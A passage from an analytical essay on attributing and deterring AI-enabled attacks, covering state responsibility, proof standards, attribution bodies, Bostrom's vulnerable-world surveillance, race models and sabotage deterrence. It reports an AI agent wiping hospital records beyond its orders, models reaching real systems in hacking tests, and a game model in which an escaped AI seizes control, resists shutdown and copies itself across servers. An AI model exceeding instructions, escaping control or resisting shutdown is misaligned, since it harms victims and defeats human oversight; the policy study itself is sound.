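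Country B's position depends on what its government did:

| What B's government did | Is the attack B's own act? |
|---|---|
| Ordered the contractor to wipe the records | Yes |
| Ran the operation throughout and could have stopped it | Yes, under effective control |
| Funded the contractor and helped plan its work, but did not control this attack | Not under effective control; overall control might apply if the contractor were an organised armed group |
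| Knew about the attack and let it continue | No, but B may have failed in a duty to stop it |
| Knew nothing | No |

The agent's autonomy complicates this. Suppose B ordered the contractor to copy the records, and the agent wiped them without being told to. If an army unit had run the agent, B would still be responsible, because a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their orders. But Chen and colleagues say that a private party's acts beyond its instructions don't count as the state's. B therefore has a legal reason to use a contractor, give narrow instructions and leave the rest to the agent. C could argue that B accepted the risk by ordering the use of such an agent. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) points out that how to assign responsibility for harm from partly autonomous systems is still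 an open question.

C may have a better case that B failed to stop the attack. In 2015 a group of UN experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. Most governments that have published a position treat this as a legal duty, usually called due diligence. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand don't accept that it binds all states. Governments that do accept the duty say it requires only reasonable efforts, and they disagree about whether B must have known of the attack or whether it is enough that B should have known.

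Due diligence spares C from having to prove who gave the contractor its orders. Chatham House suggests learning from the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on financial crime. A similar list for cyberattacks could pressure a country that keeps sheltering attackers, even if nobody could prove its role in any one attack.

### How the injured state may respond

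If the attack was B's own act and broke international law, B must stop it and repair the damage in full. If B refuses, C may take countermeasures, steps that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation or disabling the server that runs the agent. C must first call on B to comply and offer to negotiate, though it can act immediately if its rights are in urgent danger. C can't use force, and it must stop once B has complied. Its response must be proportionate to the injury. The official commentary, the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, warns that a state that responds disproportionately may itself become responsible.

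Countermeasures are meant to make B repair the damage, so they are a weak basis for deterrence by punishment. If a penalty follows only 15% of attacks, as in the earlier example, B should expect to pay only 15% of the cost of the damage, and it still gains from any attack worth more to it than that.

C can also take unfriendly but legal measures, such as expelling diplomats. These don't require proof that the attack was legally B's act, which may be one reason governments prefer them. Chatham House says that no state making a public accusation over a cyberattack has yet explicitly said that the attack breached international law.

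Force is lawful only against an "armed attack", which in practice means one on the scale of a conventional military attack. Lawyers disagree about whether C could then use force against a contractor whom B didn't control.

C could also plead necessity, which doesn't require it to attribute the attack to any state. If a grave and imminent danger threatened an essential interest and there was no other way to protect it, C could break an obligation, for example by shutting down a server abroad. These conditions are strict, but necessity may be the most useful rule against a fast-moving agent whose owner is unknown. C could use it to help stop an attack in progress, but not to punish anyone.

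### Matching proof to consequences

International law has no single standard of proof for these decisions. Chen and colleagues describe the prevailing view as a sliding scale, on which a harsher response requires stronger evidence.

A government has to weigh the harm of punishing the wrong party against the good of punishing the right one, as in the game-theory models of attribution. If a mistaken public rebuke does as much harm as a correct one does good, the government needs to be more than 50% sure it has the right party. If a mistaken air strike does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, it needs to be more than 95% sure.

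The following pairings apply the same reasoning, though no treaty lays them down:

| Standard | What it requires | What it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds | Enough reliable information to justify the belief | Censure, or a fuller investigation |
| Balance of probabilities | More likely than not | Compensation, or sanctions that are easy to reverse |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Countermeasures |
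| Beyond reasonable doubt | No rational doubt remains | Prison, and ideally force |

Military force is the hardest case because it requires the strongest proof but often leaves the least time to collect it. The OPCW's investigators took years to reach findings on chemical attacks in Syria, even though they need only reasonable grounds, while the American-led missile strikes in response came within days.

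The four lawyers disagree about how much proof a state needs when it acts without going to court. The Europeans say the law sets no particular standard, but that a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country has itself broken the law. The Chinese lawyers think some minimum standard applies, though they accept that nobody has defined it clearly.

Some scholars would make the country where an attack originated prove its innocence. Chen and colleagues find no basis for this in current law. The rule would suit the AI example, because B can search the contractor's premises and C can't. But it would make false flags very easy, since an attacker could put a country under suspicion just by renting a server there.

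### The cost of secret evidence

When the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack in 2014, it withheld some of its evidence to protect its sources, and many security experts doubted the finding. In February 2016 a group of security companies published detailed technical evidence linking the attack to the hacking group Lazarus. But the companies did not say that North Korea had sponsored the attack, according to *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017).

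Secret evidence may satisfy the accusing government, but outsiders can't judge whether it meets any standard. Allies have to decide whether to trust the accuser, and the accused can deny everything without answering the evidence. ORF America argues that governments would gain trust by publishing clear evidence. None of the governments that have set out their legal positions accepts a duty to publish evidence, although Russia says states should not make public accusations without technical evidence.

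A government may also have obtained its evidence illegally, for example by hacking into B's networks. The Chinese lawyers would not allow a public accusation to rest on such evidence. The European lawyers would allow it if the accusation was correct, but the accuser would still be responsible for the hacking.

In an AI case, the best evidence may belong to a company. Its logs could contain other customers' conversations, and an unreleased model is a valuable trade secret. An independent body could examine the logs and the model in confidence, but outsiders would have to trust that body, as they do with the OPCW's confidential evidence on Douma.

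### Plans for an attribution body

In a RAND Corporation study funded by Microsoft, Davis and colleagues proposed a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of 20 to 40 experts from security companies, universities and research institutes around the world. Victims would request investigations, and the consortium would choose which to take, much as the US Supreme Court chooses its cases. A small team would examine the evidence, and the accused could respond before the report was published. The report would set out the evidence, the level of confidence and any dissenting opinions.

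Governments could volunteer information to the consortium but could not join it. Davis and colleagues feared that states would rely on evidence they couldn't publish, shape findings to suit themselves, and steer the consortium away from their own operations. The Internet Governance Project (2017) compared the case for excluding governments to the case for keeping internet governance independent of states.

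Earlier plans from Microsoft and the Atlantic Council, a think tank, had instead included governments. In 2014 the Atlantic Council suggested a council of states that would also have a role in enforcement. A treaty could give such a body legal powers, but the states most likely to be accused would have to agree to it. The RAND design avoids that problem by giving up legal powers. The body's authority would come only from its reputation, and it would have no role in punishment.

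No existing body has the powers that the more ambitious plans call for. The CyberPeace Institute, a charity in Geneva, helps analyse attacks but can't compel anyone to give it evidence. The UN's Global Mechanism, which began work in March 2026, is a permanent forum for discussing security in cyberspace, and Chatham House has limited expectations of it.

The RAND plan has another weakness for AI because it relies on the victim to volunteer its logs. After an attack by an AI agent, the records that identify the operator may belong to the company that hosted the model, which isn't the victim and may not want to help.

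### Investigation boards modelled on air safety

Air crash investigations have a better record of cooperation. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries where the airline is based and where the aircraft was designed and built can send representatives. In the AI example, C would lead, A would send people who understood the model, and B would send people who could question the contractor.

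But these investigations aim to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. American law bars people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which encourages companies to be frank. A similar rule for AI would make disclosure less risky for a company that might otherwise hide an incident, but it would also make the board's report less useful for punishment.

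Separate investigations can establish what happened and who was responsible. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, the Dutch Safety Board identified the type of missile, and criminal investigators looked for the people responsible. A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in 2022. The European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible in 2025, 11 years after the attack, when Russia had already left the European Convention on Human Rights.

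The United States tried a similar board for cyberattacks in 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no power to demand evidence. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed an AI safety agreement called the Manchester Compact, which he wants to conclude during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

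Incident reports could give investigators an early start, and the expert checks could show them which records exist. But the announcement proposes no penalties and no body to attribute attacks. G20 agreements aren't legally binding, and as members, the United States, China and Russia could each block a stronger text. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law.

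A recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions shows the need for better evidence. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, but investigations were still under way. Speed is some evidence of automation, but it doesn't identify the model or the attacker.

### Powers a body would need beforehand

An AI attribution body would need several things in place before an attack:

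- **Logs.** Developers and hosting companies would have to keep records of what agents did and for which customer, in a form they couldn't secretly alter.
- **Model copies.** Investigators would need the exact version involved, including unreleased models, to test its behaviour or compare it with a stolen copy.
- **Legal power.** The body would have to be able to demand this evidence from companies in every participating country, without waiting for the victim's request.
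- **Checks for gaps.** Somebody would have to confirm that the records were complete.

Anthropic's experience shows why the last of these matters. In July 2026, after a review of 141,006 test sessions, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real systems during hacking tests. In September it disclosed a fourth, which it found only after examining sessions the review had left out. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, concludes that an audit's credibility is limited by how much it covers.

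Checking for gaps before an attack is a form of ex ante verification, but it can be fairly limited. A developer could keep each model and give the body only a hash, a short code computed from the model's file. Investigators would need to see the model only after an attack, when they would check that the developer's file produced the same code. They could also test whether the logging system recorded everything, without reading customers' conversations.

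The hash can't reveal a model that the developer never registered. To rule out unregistered models, inspectors would have to search for them and the chips running them, which is the hardest part of ordinary verification. Governments would probably also refuse to register their military models.

In the hospital example, the model is already public, so a registered copy would add little. The useful records are on the contractor's computers in B. If B stayed outside the agreement, investigators might identify the model but still not know who used it.

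## Harms that leave no one able to punish or be punished

An attribution body can act only if it survives the attack, and its findings deter only those who can be punished and fear it. Deterrence could therefore fail in four ways. The harm could be so great that nobody is left to punish it. The attack could make the attacker too powerful to punish. Someone could cause the harm by accident, believing it wouldn't happen. Or the attacker could be a person or an AI system that doesn't care about punishment.

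### Damage that nobody can repair

Deterrence can work against irreversible harm, as when the threat of prison prevents some murders. But it sometimes fails, and a society can rely on it only if it can survive the failures. Suppose 100 groups could each release an engineered virus, and the threat of punishment has a 99% chance of stopping each group, independently of the others. The chance that at least one goes ahead is still 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A 99% success rate would be excellent against bank fraud, but it is too low when a single failure could kill a billion people.

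If the harm would kill everyone, including its author, later punishment adds nothing. One might expect the author's fear of dying to be enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race it isn't. Tan models two states competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The leader deploys first, at a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the leader wins a prize *V*. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs each state *D*. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

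leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe harms both states equally, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Suppose the system has a 60% chance of being safe, the prize is worth 100, deployment reduces a state's payoff by 20 and a catastrophe reduces it by 1,000. Leading is then worth −360 and following −400, so the state deploys, though both states would be much better off if neither did. The state would still deploy if the catastrophe were a thousand times worse.

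This result depends on the rival deploying an equally dangerous system anyway. If the rival would also hold back, the choice would be between −360 and roughly zero. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon modelled the decision before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Fear of a shared disaster may therefore be more effective at preventing a race than at stopping one already under way.

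A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If the rival's system had only a 50% chance of being safe, following would be worth −500, and leading would be better by 140 instead of 40. This reason becomes stronger as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

### Offenders who win

Coup leaders may go to prison if they fail, but not if they succeed, because they then control the prisons. AI could create the same problem among states if it gave one of them a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that no other state could resist it.

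Let *q* be the probability that the offender escapes all punishment by winning, and *E* the expected penalty without that possibility. The threat then deters when

(1 − *q*) × *E* > *B*

where *B* is the benefit, as before. With an expected penalty of 200 and a benefit of 100, deterrence fails once *q* passes one half. A larger penalty can compensate up to a point. If *q* is 0.9, for example, *E* has to exceed 1,000. If victory is certain, no penalty is large enough.

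This formula assumes that the offender gets the same benefit whether it succeeds or fails. A bid for dominance probably benefits the offender only if it succeeds, but the benefit is then far larger. If success is worth 1,000 and failure brings an expected penalty of 200, the bid is worthwhile once its chance of success exceeds one sixth.

Experts disagree about whether AI could give any state such an advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create a missile defence that lets nothing through. Either would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. But the paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even those of a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people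 at nearly everything).

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that rivals might stay close together. In April 2025 they estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a short lead could quickly become a long one if AI systems took over AI research. Even if Fearon is right, a state may still try to win if it wrongly expects to succeed.

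For most crimes, *q* is close to zero. A gang that locks a hospital's records may get a ransom, but it doesn't gain the power to stop the police from pursuing it.

### Accidents that nobody expected

Punishment can't deter people from causing a disaster they think is impossible. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives an example from nuclear testing. American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb of 1954 to yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15, because one form of lithium they had expected to play no part released a great deal of energy. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

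During the Second World War, physicists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If they had been wrong, nobody would have survived to punish them. The Castle Bravo scientists already had good reasons to calculate the yield correctly, since the blast destroyed much of their own test equipment. A heavier penalty would not have helped them discover their error about the lithium.

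A penalty can still encourage people to look for their own mistakes. The bonds required of Texas oil producers seem to have made the industry more careful, but these were dangers it already knew about. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff did not stop the hacking test even after a clear warning.

Competition can also lead people to accept a risk they know about. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. Their leaders might have tested the bomb anyway because they feared Germany would build one first. To deter them, a threat of punishment would have to outweigh their fear of losing the war.

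### People and machines that don't fear punishment

Bostrom also asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would use one even if they would die as a result. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks they plausibly make up more than one in a million people, or over 8,000 worldwide. He writes that if a technology is destructive enough, they make deterrence "inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught".

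Bostrom estimates that deterring half of the people willing to devastate civilisation with a new technology would cut the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take. It might be one, ten or ten thousand, and Bostrom treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents the disaster only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a tenfold step, so if the uncertainty covers three to six steps, the chance of that is between 5% and 10%.

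An AI system that has escaped human control has no money or liberty to lose in the ordinary sense, though it might want to keep running. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which the AI can stay peaceful or seize control, and people can trust it or try to shut it down. If the AI does better in peace than in a confrontation, and people trust it, it stays peaceful. But the game has another stable outcome, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

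The threat of a shutdown might therefore restrain an AI that expects people to leave it alone if it behaves, but provoke one that expects a shutdown anyway. People would also have to be able to carry out the threat. An AI that had copied itself to a thousand servers would lose little if police seized one of them.

If courts still existed, they could punish the developer that let the AI escape. But the developer probably wouldn't have expected the escape, so the threat of punishment would have the same weakness as it does for other accidents. Rendall and colleagues point out that an escaped superintelligence might itself end up in charge.

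### Watching everyone

If punishment can't stop the apocalyptic residual, someone has to stop them before they act. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become far better at prevention. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting more than a decade.

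He says prevention might require everyone to wear a tag with cameras and microphones, with AI analysing the recordings as they arrive. If the AI detects something suspicious, an officer watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. If the cost fell to about $140 per person, monitoring 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. This would be ex ante verification applied to individuals instead of data centres. Governments would have to build the system in advance, because after a dangerous discovery they might have only hours or days to react. They would also need a way to make every country take part.

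Bostrom stops short of recommending that governments build a global surveillance system. He considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, warns that such a system could help despots, and doesn't decide whether its benefits outweigh its risks. He also argues that later punishment is enough for dangerous pollution, because it builds up slowly and governments can tolerate missing a few polluters. For biological risks, he suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to keep the most dangerous models on monitored servers instead of offering them for download.

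The economist Robin Hanson responded sceptically to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 Overcoming Bias post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that nobody had shown him data in which small groups were becoming more destructive. He also thought Bostrom should have looked for new dangers of stronger government as well as new benefits. The lack of a trend is only mildly reassuring, because Bostrom's argument needs just one exceptional invention, which past data wouldn't reveal. Hanson's other worry, that "bad cases make bad law", is harder to answer, because a world government that nobody could ever remove is also an unlikely but extreme possibility, and the two are hard to weigh against each other.

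Surveillance might also create more people who want to destroy civilisation. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that their number isn't fixed and that totalitarian rule radicalises many of them. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death, but a novel isn't evidence of how often this happens. On Bostrom's reasoning, doubling the group would raise the risk of total devastation only slightly. But the number of smaller attacks, each killing thousands, might rise roughly in proportion to the group's size. Ćirković would prefer that researchers identify dangerous lines of technology in advance, so that governments can control them at the source.

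### Punishing before the disaster

Most harm from AI is much smaller than this. Fraud, break-ins and attacks on hospitals happen repeatedly, and both the offender and the government survive them, so governments can punish early cases and improve their methods.

Punishing smaller incidents might also help prevent larger ones, which is the idea behind Weil's damages for near misses. Tan doubts that a limited disaster would stop a race, because the winner's prize would be as large as before. This is convincing for a disaster that hurts both competitors equally, since the harm cancels out, as it does in the catastrophe. But a penalty that falls only on the developer responsible doesn't cancel out, so it could deter developers even if the disaster alone would not.

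Governments can also punish dangerous conduct before it hurts anyone, as they do with drunk driving. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the penalty has to come beforehand, because nobody would be left to impose it. Governments could make it an offence to conceal an incident or to deploy an untested system. Tan proposes that developers deposit money with an independent custodian and lose it if they deploy a system without a safety certificate, even if no harm follows.

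In the earlier example, a state certain to lose a deposit of just over 40 would do better to follow than to lead. Deterring a state that expected a much larger prize would take a larger deposit. Tan wants each state to be as cautious as a planner who counted both states' losses, and calculates that this requires a deposit of 2*D*, or 2,000 in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. But that formula assumes a state loses the deposit only if its system turns out to be unsafe. If every uncertified deployment forfeits the deposit, as the proposal provides, it need only be 2(1 − *π*)*D*, or 800. For a real global catastrophe, that would still be far too much to post, though smaller deposits would deter some deployments.

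A state that expected to dominate the world might also be willing to lose the deposit. Tan therefore suggests promising the loser a share of the prize as well. In the example, following becomes better than leading once that share exceeds one third. However, this relies on the winner keeping its promise when nobody could force it to.

Inspectors would still have to look for secret deployments, for example by an army. A rule about deployment would also not cover harm that happens during testing, as happened at Hugging Face.

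### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states should deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at it before it can succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks or, eventually, strikes on data centres. MAIM is meant for states, and Hendrycks and colleagues think governments must keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, because threats may not change terrorists' intentions.

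Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) avoids the problem of a winner no one can punish, and no one has to establish who carried out an attack. But the saboteur has to detect the project while it is still in preparation, so MAIM depends on spying or inspection. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that detection is harder than the proposal allows for. A saboteur with poor intelligence could also attack a harmless project, which is equivalent to punishing the wrong party.

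Wildeford and Delaney see other weaknesses. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. The victim might rebuild its data centres or retaliate. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer to risk American dominance rather than attack. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also doubts that states could monitor the limits or that their threats would be credible.

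Researchers at the RAND Corporation raised a further objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose a project costs 20 and success is worth 100. If sabotage works 70% of the time, the project still brings in 30 on average, which is more than it costs. Sabotage would have to work more than 80% of the time to deter the state, unless the saboteur also threatened a further penalty.

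Hendrycks and Khoja answered their critics in September 2025. They now compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme instead of relying on the comparison with nuclear retaliation. They say MAIM would be useful even if it only delayed superintelligence for some years, or pushed a determined rival towards safer methods. They also argue that many of the dangers critics describe, such as attacks based on poor intelligence, come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. That is partly right, but a policy of threatening sabotage could still encourage such attacks by making them seem legitimate.

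Their clearest red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems build the next generation without people. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to intervene, while one critic thinks it could take days or weeks. Crossing the line may also be hard to detect. Rendall and colleagues note that AI agents already do a crucial part of the engineering at AI companies, and a rival could not easily tell from outside when the last people had stopped contributing.

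The threat also depends on projects remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals would see it as an escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) regard deterrence as promising, but expect it to slow AI development, not stop it permanently. They warn that if developers made their systems very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable.

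The more stable forms of MAIM include verification. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states won't build a verification system without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would provide one. Tan's model supports verification early in a race, because a state that knows its rival is far behind can afford to be careful. Near the end, the same information could be dangerous, because a state that learned its rival was about to win might rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own.
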